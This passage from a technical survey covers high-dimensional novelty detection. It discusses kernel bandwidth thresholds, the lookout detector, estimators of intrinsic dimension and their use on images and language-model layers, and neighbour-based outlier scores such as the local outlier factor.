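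*Bandwidth selection for kernel estimation in mixed multi-dimensional spaces* (2007) notes that the square-root rule needs two settings, a constant of proportionality and a preliminary bandwidth, and calls its use on high-dimensional data with several clusters an open problem. The standard example shows one reason. In 100 dimensions, the logarithm of the true density varies between normal points with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the preliminary estimate were exact, an example whose log density was one standard deviation below average would have a bump 34 times as wide as that of an example with average log density, compared with 1.4 times in one dimension. Widths based on the distance to the k-th neighbour have the opposite problem. In 100 dimensions, these distances differ by only a few per cent between typical normal points, so the widths are little different from a single fixed h.

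### When a few examples supply the whole estimate

The usual theory of bandwidths keeps d fixed and lets n grow until every bump covers many examples. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, let both grow together, with

$$n = e^{\alpha d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln n}{d}$$

where α stays constant. They argue that this describes machine learning better, and give the example of 10,000 images in 500 dimensions, for which α = 0.018. Both authors are physicists, and they treat the density estimate like a sum over energy states in a disordered material. Each term is exponentially large or small in d, and the number of terms is also exponential in d, so the outcome depends on which exponent is larger.

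The density estimate at a typical new point x varies with the random set of examples used to compute it. The way it varies changes at two values of the bandwidth h.

- Above the higher threshold, $h_{\mathrm{CLT}}$, many examples contribute and the central limit theorem holds. The estimate varies around its average with a Gaussian spread, as in the usual theory.
- Between the thresholds, the estimate is still usually close to its average, but rare sets of examples dominate the variance. The fluctuations have a heavy tail and the standard deviation no longer describes them.
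- Below the lower threshold, $h_G$, a few nearby examples supply almost the whole estimate. The average over all possible sets is exponentially larger than the typical value, because very rare sets with an unusually close example dominate it.

In the standard example, with 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the average estimate over possible data sets is a poor guide to the estimate from a typical one. Silverman's rule gives h = 0.89. At this width, the average at a typical normal point comes mainly from examples about 8 away, but fewer than one data set in 10 million contains an example within that distance. The nearest example is typically 10.9 away, so in nearly every data set the estimate depends mainly on the few examples at about 11. Bumps fall off so steeply at that distance that the nearest example counts for far more than the thousands farther out.

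For Gaussian data with unit variance and Gaussian bumps, Biroli and Mézard's results reduce to two equations. The lower threshold is the value of h that solves

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{h^2}\right) - \frac{h^2}{(1+h^2)^2}\right]$$

and the higher one solves

$$\alpha = -\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+h^2)^2}\right) + \frac{1}{(1+h^2)(2+h^2)}$$

At α = 0.1, $h_G \approx 1.37$ and $h_{\mathrm{CLT}} \approx 1.61$. Both thresholds fall as α rises, because with more examples the neighbours are closer and narrower bumps can reach them. Two sentences in the paper state the opposite, but its formulas clearly give a decrease, with $h_G$ close to $e^{-\alpha}$ for large α.

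Biroli and Mézard checked the theory with 164 examples in 51 dimensions, which also gives α = 0.1. They drew one new point, generated 100,000 sets of examples, and computed the estimate at that point for each set. With h = 3, well above both thresholds, the logarithms of the estimates clustered around the logarithm of their average. With h = 0.9, close to the best value for mean squared error, they clustered clearly below it. The ratio z of the estimate to its typical value had a heavy tail that fell as $z^{-(1+m)}$, and the theory predicted m = 0.44. When m is below 1, the tail is so heavy that the average is a poor guide to the estimate from a typical set.

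The same m also measures how much a few examples dominate the estimate. Suppose we pick an example at random twice from the full set, each time with probability proportional to its contribution. Below the lower threshold, the chance of picking the same example both times is 1 − m on average. In the experiment with h = 0.9, this chance is 56%, even though there are 164 examples.

To find the best h, Biroli and Mézard minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because rare sets of examples distort the average squared error. For Gaussian data the minimum always lies below the lower threshold. With Gaussian bumps it has a simple form:

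$$h = \frac{r_{\min}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the typical distance from a new point to its nearest example. Points drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian bump of width h lie about h√d from its centre, so at the best width, the new point is as far from its nearest example as a typical draw from that example's bump. At α = 0.1, this gives h ≈ 1.04. Simulations with 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions agreed closely with the predicted divergence for three different bump shapes.

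The table applies the formulas to the standard example with 10,000 data points. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large d, so the values for ten dimensions are rough.

| Dimensions d | Silverman's rule | Lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence | Lower threshold $h_G$ | Higher threshold $h_{\mathrm{CLT}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.66 |
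| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 2.85 | 3.38 |

In ten dimensions, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth near the higher threshold, where the usual theory still works. In 100 and 1,000 dimensions, its bandwidth is far below the lower threshold, as is the one that likelihood cross-validation targets. For Gaussian bumps, m equals $(h/h_G)^2$, so with Silverman's rule the chance of picking the same example twice is about 61% in 100 dimensions and 88% in 1,000. In these higher dimensions, a kernel detector with a standard bandwidth is effectively a nearest-neighbour detector, though its user may believe that it averages over thousands of examples.

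Even at the best bandwidth, the density estimate is very inaccurate. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, it is typically less than a millionth of the true density.

These results hold for densities in which distances concentrate, such as Gaussians with many comparable directions. Biroli and Mézard sketch an extension to mixtures of a few such densities. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes an average over directions, and directions whose variance is far below h² contribute almost nothing to it. Data with 1,000 coordinates but only ten directions of substantial variance are therefore much closer to the case in the first row of the table than to the case in the last.

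### The best width for detection

The bandwidth h that gives the most accurate density estimate may not be the best one for novelty detection, which depends on ranking points correctly near the threshold. In the standard example in 100 dimensions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is lowest at h ≈ 1.05, but the detector ranks points better with a much larger h.

In *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, Doss and Weng (2018) choose h to estimate the boundary accurately. They minimise the expected probability that a point falls in either the true region where the density exceeds the threshold or the estimated region, but not both. This error depends only on how the density behaves at the boundary and, if the user fixes the share of normal points to accept instead of the density level, on the total probability inside.

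For round bumps and a density with a single, symmetric peak, they show that the best h is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, the same power as for density error but with a different constant. In earlier one-dimensional simulations, Samworth and Wand found that the two choices of h can differ greatly.

The method is hard to use in many dimensions. It requires an integral over the boundary, and Doss and Weng's software handles only two dimensions, where the boundary is a curve. The relative error of the chosen h also shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(d+8)}$, which is slow when d is large. For 10,000 examples this factor is 0.16 in two dimensions and 0.84 in 100, so the guarantee is almost useless in 100 dimensions.

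Users of a novelty detector have no labelled novelties, so they cannot choose the bandwidth h by trying several values and keeping the one that catches the most. The false-alarm rate cannot guide the choice either, because a threshold set on held-out normal examples keeps it at the chosen level for every h. Artificial novelties are a possible substitute, but in 100 dimensions points spread evenly over a large cube are too easy to separate from the data, and more realistic ones would favour whichever bandwidth suits the faults their designer had in mind. The choice of h therefore depends on an assumption about where novel points will appear, even when a formula sets it.

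### How lookout chooses its bandwidth

Lookout, the detector of Hyndman and colleagues, takes its bandwidth from the gaps between examples. The procedure can be pictured as balls growing around all the examples at the same speed. Each example starts as its own group. When balls from two groups touch, the groups merge, and the algorithm records the distance between the two examples whose balls touched. After n − 1 merges, one group is left. Topologists call the recorded distances Rips death diameters, and they are the same distances at which single-linkage clustering joins groups. For the examples at 1, 2, 3 and 6, they are 1, 1 and 3.

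The original version, from 2022, sorted these distances, found the largest jump between neighbouring values, and took the value just below it, which is 1 in the small example. The idea was that distances below the jump connect normal points and those above it connect outliers. The 2026 revision uses the 98th percentile of the distances instead. In both versions, h is the square root of the chosen distance. Taking the square root makes the result depend on the units of measurement, which is one more reason to standardise the data first.

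The full procedure has five steps.

1. Standardise the data by their estimated covariance.
2. Compute the merging distances and take their 98th percentile as the squared width.
3. Estimate the density at every point, both with and without that point's own bump.
4. Take the negative logarithms of the densities that include the point's own bump, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 10% of them. This is the standard model for values beyond a high threshold.
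5. Use the fitted distribution to find how probable a density as low as each point's leave-one-out density would be, and flag the point if the probability is below 0.001.

Hyndman and colleagues replaced the largest jump for two reasons. Outliers can determine where the jump occurs, so the bandwidth can depend on the points the detector is supposed to find. The jump is also unreliable for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are fairly common. A kernel estimate converges on the true density only if h shrinks as the examples accumulate, though not too quickly. In a heavy-tailed sample, new examples keep landing far from all others, so the largest merging distances may not shrink.

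They prove part of this. For Gaussian data, even the largest merging distance goes to zero as the sample grows. For a certain heavy-tailed density in three or more dimensions, a merging distance near the top of the list exceeds 1 with probability at least 1/4, however large the sample. The proof covers a fixed position in the list, but the position of the largest jump is random, so they call the failure of the original rule likely but leave it unproved.

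A fixed percentile such as the 98th avoids the problem, because the isolated points in the tail make up a shrinking share of the sample. Hyndman and colleagues prove that the estimate then converges for smooth densities, including heavy-tailed ones. The squared width shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/d}$, while the best rate for density error is $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. These rates match only in four dimensions, and in higher dimensions lookout's bumps stay wider than is best for density error. They accept this because they care more about the tails than about the error over the whole space.

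They compared the two versions in four simulations with two variables. The revision found more anomalies when they came from a more spread-out gamma distribution, and also when they formed a ring just outside a Gaussian cloud. In the other two simulations, the versions performed about equally well, except that the original did slightly better on the largest samples. In some illustrative examples, the revision raised more false alarms, mostly in sparse regions. The revision gave more plausible results on records of geyser eruptions and wine prices, but neither data set has labels to check them against.

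Three further simulations included four competing detectors. One had 400 normal points in six dimensions and five anomalies that differed in a single coordinate. As the anomalies moved farther out, the revised version was better than the original at deciding which points to flag, but the two ranked the points equally well. Another simulation placed anomalies in the hole of a ring-shaped cloud in three dimensions.

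The highest-dimensional test used 500 points spread uniformly through a 20-dimensional cube of side 1. One point was gradually made anomalous by setting its coordinates to 0.9 one at a time. This is an easy case for a kernel detector with wide Gaussian bumps. Each point is typically more than 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so lookout's width also exceeds 1, while each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.29. With bumps this wide, the score is close to the distance from the mean. Once all 20 coordinates are 0.9, the anomaly's squared distance from the mean is about 4.6 standard deviations above the average for normal points, so it is easy to detect.

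Hyndman and colleagues report good results with lookout in up to about 20 dimensions. They expect it to perform poorly in very high dimensions and suggest reducing the dimension first.

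## Intrinsic dimension of images, text and network representations

An image whose pixels are set at random almost never looks like a handwritten digit. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a digit varies in a limited number of ways, such as its slant or the thickness of its strokes. If normal examples vary in only m ways, m is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and the laws for neighbour distances and density estimates may depend on m instead of d.

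### What intrinsic dimension means

The usual definition of intrinsic dimension uses manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts. On an m-dimensional manifold, m coordinates are enough to describe a small neighbourhood of any point (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). A circle in the plane has m = 1 and d = 2, because a single angle specifies each point. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a manifold with m much smaller than d.

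Intrinsic dimension differs from linear dimension, which *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) describes as the number of dimensions a flat subspace needs to keep a chosen share of the variation. A circle has a linear dimension of 2 because no straight line contains it. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that manifold dimension, the rank of the covariance matrix and the number of statistical factors are different properties and can have different values.

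A useful definition of intrinsic dimension has to require smooth coordinates or refer to distances. Some papers define it only as the smallest number of coordinates that describe the data without losing information. That number is always one, because the digits of several coordinates can be interleaved into a single number. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. This mapping can move neighbouring points far apart, although Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse*, proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier still approaches the lowest possible error after a one-to-one mapping of this kind, given unlimited data.

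The pointwise dimension refers to distances. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it as

$$m(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln P(B(x, r))}{\ln r}$$

where $P(B(x, r))$ is the probability that a normal point falls within distance r of x. On an m-dimensional manifold with a bounded, positive density, this probability is proportional to $r^m$ for small r, so the limit is m. Local intrinsic dimension is the same growth rate around a single point. A finite sample has no examples at all within a small enough radius, so in practice the rate has to come from a finite radius.

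These definitions can give different answers for the same data. Suppose normal points lie around a circle of radius 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001 towards or away from the centre. The underlying circle has dimension 1. The noisy points fill a thin band of the plane, so their pointwise dimension is 2. The growth rate at a finite radius depends on the radius:

| Radius r around a point on the circle | Effect of doubling r on the probability | Growth rate |
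|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 times as high | 2 |
| 0.05 | twice as high | 1 |
| 3 | no change | 0 |

More data can raise the intrinsic dimension that affects a nearest-neighbour detector, because the detector depends on the data's structure at the scale of its neighbour distances, which shrink as examples are added. With 100 examples around the circle, the median distance to the nearest one is about 0.02, and the data look one-dimensional at that scale. The data look two-dimensional with a million examples, when the median distance is about 0.00006 in the middle of the band.

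### Two estimators based on neighbour distances

Let $T_j$ be the distance from x to its j-th nearest example. If the density is constant near x, the k − 1 examples closer than $T_k$ are spread evenly through an m-dimensional ball of radius $T_k$. Each lies within distance r of x with probability $(r/T_k)^m$, so the logarithm of $T_k$ divided by its distance has an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. Averaging these logarithms estimates 1/m, and inverting the average gives the maximum-likelihood estimate that Levina and Bickel derived in 2004:

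$$\hat{m}_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

For example, if the five nearest examples are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the four logarithms are 0.693, 0.357, 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.345, and the estimate is 2.9.

An estimate for a whole data set combines the estimates at all the points. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) mentions the arithmetic and harmonic means as ways to do this. The choice matters when k is small because, under the constant-density assumption, the arithmetic mean is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2) on average, which is 2 for k = 3 and 1.06 for k = 20. The harmonic mean, which MacKay and Ghahramani proposed, avoids most of this error by averaging the logarithms over all points before inverting.

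TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the ratio μ of the second neighbour distance to the first. By the same argument, μ exceeds a value t with probability $t^{-m}$. If F is the share of ratios up to μ, then

$$-\ln(1 - F) = m \ln \mu$$

so plotting the left side against ln μ gives a straight line through the origin with slope m. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), which applies TwoNN to the internal states of a language model, sets out the steps: compute the ratio at every point, sort the ratios, and fit the slope. Suppose five points have these ratios:

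| Ratio μ | ln μ | Share F | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.7 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.0 | infinite |

The last row cannot be used in the fit. The least-squares slope through the other four is 2.9. Applied to the same ratios, the maximum-likelihood formula with k = 2 gives 2.4 with the harmonic mean and 4.4 with the arithmetic mean. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, since the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ even under ideal conditions, which is about 45% for five points and 1% for 10,000.

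In theory, finding the dimension is much easier than estimating the density. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a proof that, for noise-free data on manifolds with bounded curvature, the worst-case probability of choosing the wrong dimension falls exponentially with the sample size n.

### Why the estimates can be wrong

Both estimators assume that the density is constant within the neighbourhood, but high-dimensional neighbourhoods are too wide for this to hold. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, a typical normal point is about 11 away from the nearest of 10,000 examples. At that radius, the probability of falling within distance $r$ of the point grows roughly like $r^{53}$ instead of $r^{100}$, so the estimators return about half the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer show that the underestimate becomes drastic as the true dimension rises further, and note that current image embeddings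 have up to 4,096 coordinates.

The same weakness appears at lower dimensions. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 1,000 points from spheres of dimension 2 to 20. Five of them, including TwoNN and maximum likelihood, fell further below the true value as the dimension rose. Local principal component analysis, which counts the directions of substantial variance around each point, was one of the three that did not, but it was also one of the two that deteriorated most on a surface with strongly varying curvature.

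Noise has the opposite effect. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions and compared the results of their estimator, L2N2, with published results for other estimators.

| Standard deviation of noise | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN | L2N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
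| 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

The value of 8.6 for TwoNN looks wrong. If the sphere has radius 1, the nearest examples are about 0.35 apart, and noise of 0.01 lengthens that distance by only about 1%. L2N2 uses the same two neighbour distances as TwoNN, and its estimate hardly changes. The published experiments may have used a different scale for the noise. Noise of 0.1 adds more to the distance between two points than the original gap, so every method that relies on close neighbours should give higher estimates.

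Estimators tend to underestimate high intrinsic dimensions, so researchers often treat an estimate as a lower bound. But noise can push an estimate above the dimension of the underlying surface, so the bound may not hold for noisy data.

Larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise but include more of the surface's curvature. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that maximum-likelihood estimates for 1,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere fell as the number of neighbours increased, and levelled off between about 20 and 50 neighbours. Ong and colleagues describe a plainer failure on a helix, which is a one-dimensional curve. With 2,500 points, a point's eighth neighbour can lie on the next turn of the helix, so the curve no longer looks one-dimensional.

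Such failures are hard to recognise in real data because its true dimension is unknown. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) therefore uses standard synthetic manifolds with intrinsic dimensions from 1 to 70 and at most 96 coordinates, far fewer than the number of pixel values in an ordinary photograph.

### What "universal" means for L2N2

L2N2 takes the logarithm twice. In the simplest version, it averages −ln(ln μ) over all points, where μ is again the ratio of the second neighbour distance to the first. Since ln μ behaves like a standard exponential variable divided by m, this average tends to ln m + γ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Subtracting γ and taking the exponential gives the estimate, which is 1.8 for the five ratios above. (One remark in the paper implies adding the constant, but its theorem requires subtracting it.)

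Ong and colleagues call the estimator universal because this limit is the same whenever the examples are drawn independently from a smooth manifold, with a density that has a finite upper bound and a lower bound above zero.

1. As n grows, the neighbourhood of each point looks like randomly scattered points with constant density in m dimensions.
2. Points whose neighbours stay far away become too rare to affect the average.
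3. For constant density, the average of −ln(ln μ) is exactly ln m + γ. The density cancels because it rescales both distances equally.

The Levina–Bickel estimator is also universal, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge, so universality does not explain why L2N2 performs better. They suggest that 1/ln μ is too sensitive to small values of ln μ, while ln(ln μ) is not. The problem is severe when k = 2, because 1/ln μ then has an infinite mean.

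The universality result also does not apply to a fixed sample size. For finite samples, L2N2 replaces the theoretical constants with ones fitted to simulated Gaussian data, and these depend on the range of dimensions in the simulation. Ong and colleagues used dimensions 1 to 20 for the benchmarks and 10 to 40 for most real data, so the user has to guess the approximate intrinsic dimension before estimating it. For the higher range, the fitted constants were still far from their theoretical values even at large sample sizes. The correction also assumes that the data depart from constant density about as much as a Gaussian does.

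On 24 synthetic manifolds with 5,000 points each, L2N2's average error was 9.3%, compared with 10.2% for TwoNN and 11.7% for maximum likelihood. The advantage was clearer on spheres of dimension 10 to 40, where L2N2's estimates stayed close to the true dimension while the other two methods increasingly underestimated it.

### Measured values for images

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the maximum-likelihood estimator with the harmonic mean to estimate the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets. For ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each, the estimate was between 26 and 43.

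| Images | Coordinates | Estimate with k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | varies | 22 | 33 | 36 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 |

The choice of k changes the estimates by more than half, though it hardly affects the order of the collections. The estimates rise with k, the reverse of what Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux saw on the sphere. One possible cause is near-duplicate pictures, which make the distance to the first neighbour very small and so lower the estimate when k is small. Resolution also affects the estimates, which were only 15 to 22 for pairs of ImageNet classes reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

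To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a generative network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture of a dog. They let only ten of the numbers vary, so the intrinsic dimension was at most ten, and the estimates were close to that. This supports the method for realistic images of low dimension, but the estimates fall short mainly at higher dimensions. They also decided against using TwoNN because it gave unreasonable values for some images in early tests.

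Later estimates are higher. Ong and colleagues found that L2N2 gave higher estimates than TwoNN on both MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For single digits, four estimators gave values between 13 and 31, while Pope and colleagues had obtained at most 13 for all ten digits together. Three estimators agreed more closely on recordings of spoken letters with 617 features each, giving values of about 10 to 12.

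As further evidence for L2N2, Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Errors were about a fifth higher with a layer as wide as TwoNN's estimate than with one as wide as L2N2's, and widening the layer beyond L2N2's estimate brought no improvement. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because an autoencoder can need a layer wider than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but no single continuous coordinate covers it without a break.

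A single estimate of intrinsic dimension can also hide differences within a data set. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that image classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, so an estimate for the whole collection mixes those dimensions.

### Text and the layers of language models

Text has no natural coordinates, so researchers measure the intrinsic dimension of the vectors a language model uses to represent it, which change from layer to layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the TwoNN estimator to six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates per layer. Each model's highest layer estimate was about 19 to 22, or 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates. Maximum likelihood estimates were close to the TwoNN estimates except at the input layer, where they were much higher.

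*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used larger models, whose representations have more than 3,500 coordinates, and 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia, divided into five sets of 10,000. It applied TwoNN to each model's representation of the last token, the final piece of text in a passage. The estimated dimensions peaked in the middle layers and stayed orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates.

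Schulte and Rügamer argue that these figures cannot be the true intrinsic dimensions. Almost every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. Points within distance r of x end up within Lr of the layer's output for x, so the probability around that output cannot shrink faster with the radius than it did around x. The pointwise dimension therefore cannot rise across such a layer. But the estimates rise in the early layers of image networks and of the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested on 10,000 text prompts.

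Schulte and Rügamer add that the exact pointwise dimension of text representations is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so finite texts form a countable set, and a ball of small enough radius r around a text's representation contains almost no probability beyond that text's own. They do not extend this argument to images, which they treat as continuous. But stored pixel values are whole numbers, so the limit as r goes to zero is an idealisation for both text and images.

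The estimates can still be meaningful for novelty detection, because the theorem applies only in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. A detector works at the distance of its neighbours, where a layer can raise the growth rate. For example, if a layer makes the noisy band around the circle 100 times as thick, the growth rate at radius 0.05 rises from 1 to nearly 2, although the pointwise dimension is 2 both before and after.

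Schulte and Rügamer's measurements fit this reading. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards one and the estimates rose. The estimates also tracked a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. A rise in estimated dimension therefore seems to show that variation has spread to more directions at the scale of the neighbours, which makes near and far neighbours harder to tell apart.

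### What a low intrinsic dimension improves

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018) show in *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension* how the error of a kernel density estimate depends on the dimension of the data. Their volume dimension v is the largest exponent for which every ball of small radius r has probability at most a constant times $r^v$. (If no largest exponent exists, v is the limit of those that work.) A bounded density has v = m on a well-behaved m-dimensional manifold and v = d on the full d-dimensional space.

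They compare the estimate with its own average over possible samples, so their result covers random error but not bias. Under mild conditions, the largest error at any point, for any bandwidth of at least h, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/h)}{n\,h^{2d - v}}}$$

and no bound can improve on this apart from the logarithm. At first sight, a low v makes matters worse, since it increases the exponent of h in the denominator. But when the data lie on an m-dimensional manifold, dividing by $h^d$ makes the estimate itself grow like $h^{m-d}$ as h shrinks. Dividing by $h^m$ instead changes no rankings and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{n h^m}$, apart from the logarithm. The number of examples under a bump is about $n h^m$, so this is the usual error of a count.

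If the bias is still of order h², balancing bias and variance gives the same rate as before, with m in place of d. A detector for data with m = 5 and d = 784 could then learn about as quickly as one for ordinary five-dimensional data.

A small part of the data can also make the volume dimension low. Kim and colleagues show that the volume dimension of a mixture of distributions equals the lowest value among its components. If a faulty camera returns the same blank frame in 1% of normal cases, v is zero, because a ball of any size around that frame has a probability of at least 1%. The other 99% of the images are no easier to model as a result. A density that is infinite at one point can lower v in the same way, even if the data fill the whole space.

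Pope and colleagues tested how intrinsic dimension affects classification. They generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 varying numbers, and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. The networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when the pictures were generated from more varying numbers. Enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 up to 256 by 256 pixels made little difference. This is partly expected, because they enlarged the pictures by repeating pixels, which adds coordinates but no new variation. Sets of real images with higher estimated dimensions were generally harder to learn, with some exceptions. Unlike a novelty detector, these networks learned from labelled examples of both classes.

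### Why the curse does not go away

An intrinsic dimension of 20 to 40 is far below the number of pixels, but it is still high for methods that rely on neighbours. The table repeats the earlier calculations for 10,000 examples, with m in place of d. The nearest-distance column is for the centre of an evenly filled ball of radius 1, and the next column is for the standard example. The last two columns give the factor by which the data must grow.

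| Intrinsic dimension m | Median nearest distance | Farthest / nearest | To halve the nearest distance | To halve the typical density error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 5.4 | 1,024 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 1 million times | 4,096 times |
| 40 | 0.79 | 2.1 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ times | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.6 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ times | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ times |

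A low intrinsic dimension helps, since the contrast between near and far neighbours is clearly better at 20 dimensions than at 100. But halving the density error at m = 20 still takes thousands of times as much data. If ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million pictures were spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 with 26 to 43 dimensions, the picture nearest the centre would typically be 0.57 to 0.72 away from it.

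These calculations describe only the normal data, and a novel point may lie off their manifold. If the normal images have m = 20 and d = 784, a point on the manifold can leave it in 764 independent directions, and an estimate of m does not show which of these directions matter.

A detector can also miss novel points that lie off the manifold. Suppose that normal points have 100 coordinates, of which the first 20 are independent standard Gaussians and the other 80 are always zero. With 10,000 examples, a normal point is typically 3.2 from its nearest example, and this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.4 across points. If a novel point has ordinary values in the first 20 coordinates but a 1 in the 21st, its distance to the nearest example rises only to $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.4$, well within the normal range. The 21st coordinate would have to reach about 2.3 before a detector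 with a 5% false-alarm rate had an even chance of flagging the point.

Ordinary variation along the manifold hides the departure, as irrelevant coordinates do. If the point had a 1 in all 80 unused coordinates, the distance would be about 9.5 and detection would be easy. A small departure in a few directions stands out only if the detector separates those directions from the rest, which is the aim of methods that project onto fewer dimensions.

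Points off the manifold can also change the local intrinsic dimension. Moving a point off the manifold adds the same amount to its squared distance from every example, so the ratios between its neighbour distances move towards one and the estimated dimension at that point rises. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) report earlier work on the hidden layers of image classifiers, where inputs that an attacker had slightly altered to cause errors had a higher local intrinsic dimension than natural ones. Movement off the manifold may help explain this result.

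The unused directions are harder to find when the manifold is curved. The manifold in the example above is flat, so 20 normal points are enough to determine it exactly. A curved manifold has different unused directions at every point, and Pope and colleagues cite a proof that the number of examples needed to learn one grows exponentially with m.

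## Outlier scores built for many dimensions

The k-nearest-neighbour score compares one distance with one threshold. Researchers have proposed other scores for high-dimensional data, most of which still start from the neighbours. They may compare a point with its neighbours, use the directions in which the examples lie, or count how often other points have that point as a neighbour. Most of these scores rank the points of an unlabelled data set that may contain outliers. They also work as novelty detectors if the neighbours come from the normal examples and the threshold is set on held-out examples.

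A nearest-neighbour score can miss faulty records in unlabelled data when they lie close together. Suppose the examples at 1, 2, 3 and 6 are joined by two faulty records at 20 and 20.1. Each faulty record is only 0.1 from the other, so both look normal when k = 1. In *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data*, Talagala, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2019) instead list the distances from a record to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and use the distance just after the largest jump as its score. For the record at 20, the distances are 0.1, 14, 17 and so on, so the score is 14. This works only if k is at least as large as the group of faulty records.

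### Density relative to the neighbours

A single distance threshold works badly if some normal examples are tightly packed and others are spread out. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares a point's distance to its neighbours with the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. It starts from the reachability distance from p to an example o,

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\{\mathrm{dist}_k(o),\ \mathrm{dist}(p, o)\}$$

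where $\mathrm{dist}_k(o)$ is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. Taking the larger value smooths out chance differences between very close points. If $a_k(p)$ is the average reachability distance from p to its k neighbours, then

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{a_k(p)}{a_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(p)$ is the set of those neighbours. A value near 1 means that p is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much larger value suggests novelty.

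Suppose the normal examples form a dense group at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a sparse group at 10, 11, 12 and 13. With k = 2, the distance to the second neighbour is 0.6 for a new point at 0.8 and 0.7 for one at 12.7. The point at 12.7 therefore scores as slightly more novel by plain distance, even though it lies inside the sparse group and the point at 0.8 lies well outside the dense one. For the point at 0.8, $a_k$ is 0.55, compared with 0.15 for each of its neighbours, so its local outlier factor is about 3.7. For the point at 12.7, $a_k$ is 1.5, the same as for both its neighbours, so its factor is 1.

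This comparison corrects for uneven density, which can occur in any number of dimensions, but it does not prevent distance concentration. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, defines a score as concentrating if, for any chosen percentage, nearly all points score within that percentage of a typical point once d is large enough. He proves that both the k-nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor concentrate when the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution. Under his approximation for the k-nearest-neighbour distance, a point in the standard example with 100 dimensions must have a squared length about 3 standard deviations above average to score 10% above a typical point. In 10,000 dimensions, it must be about 30 standard deviations above average.

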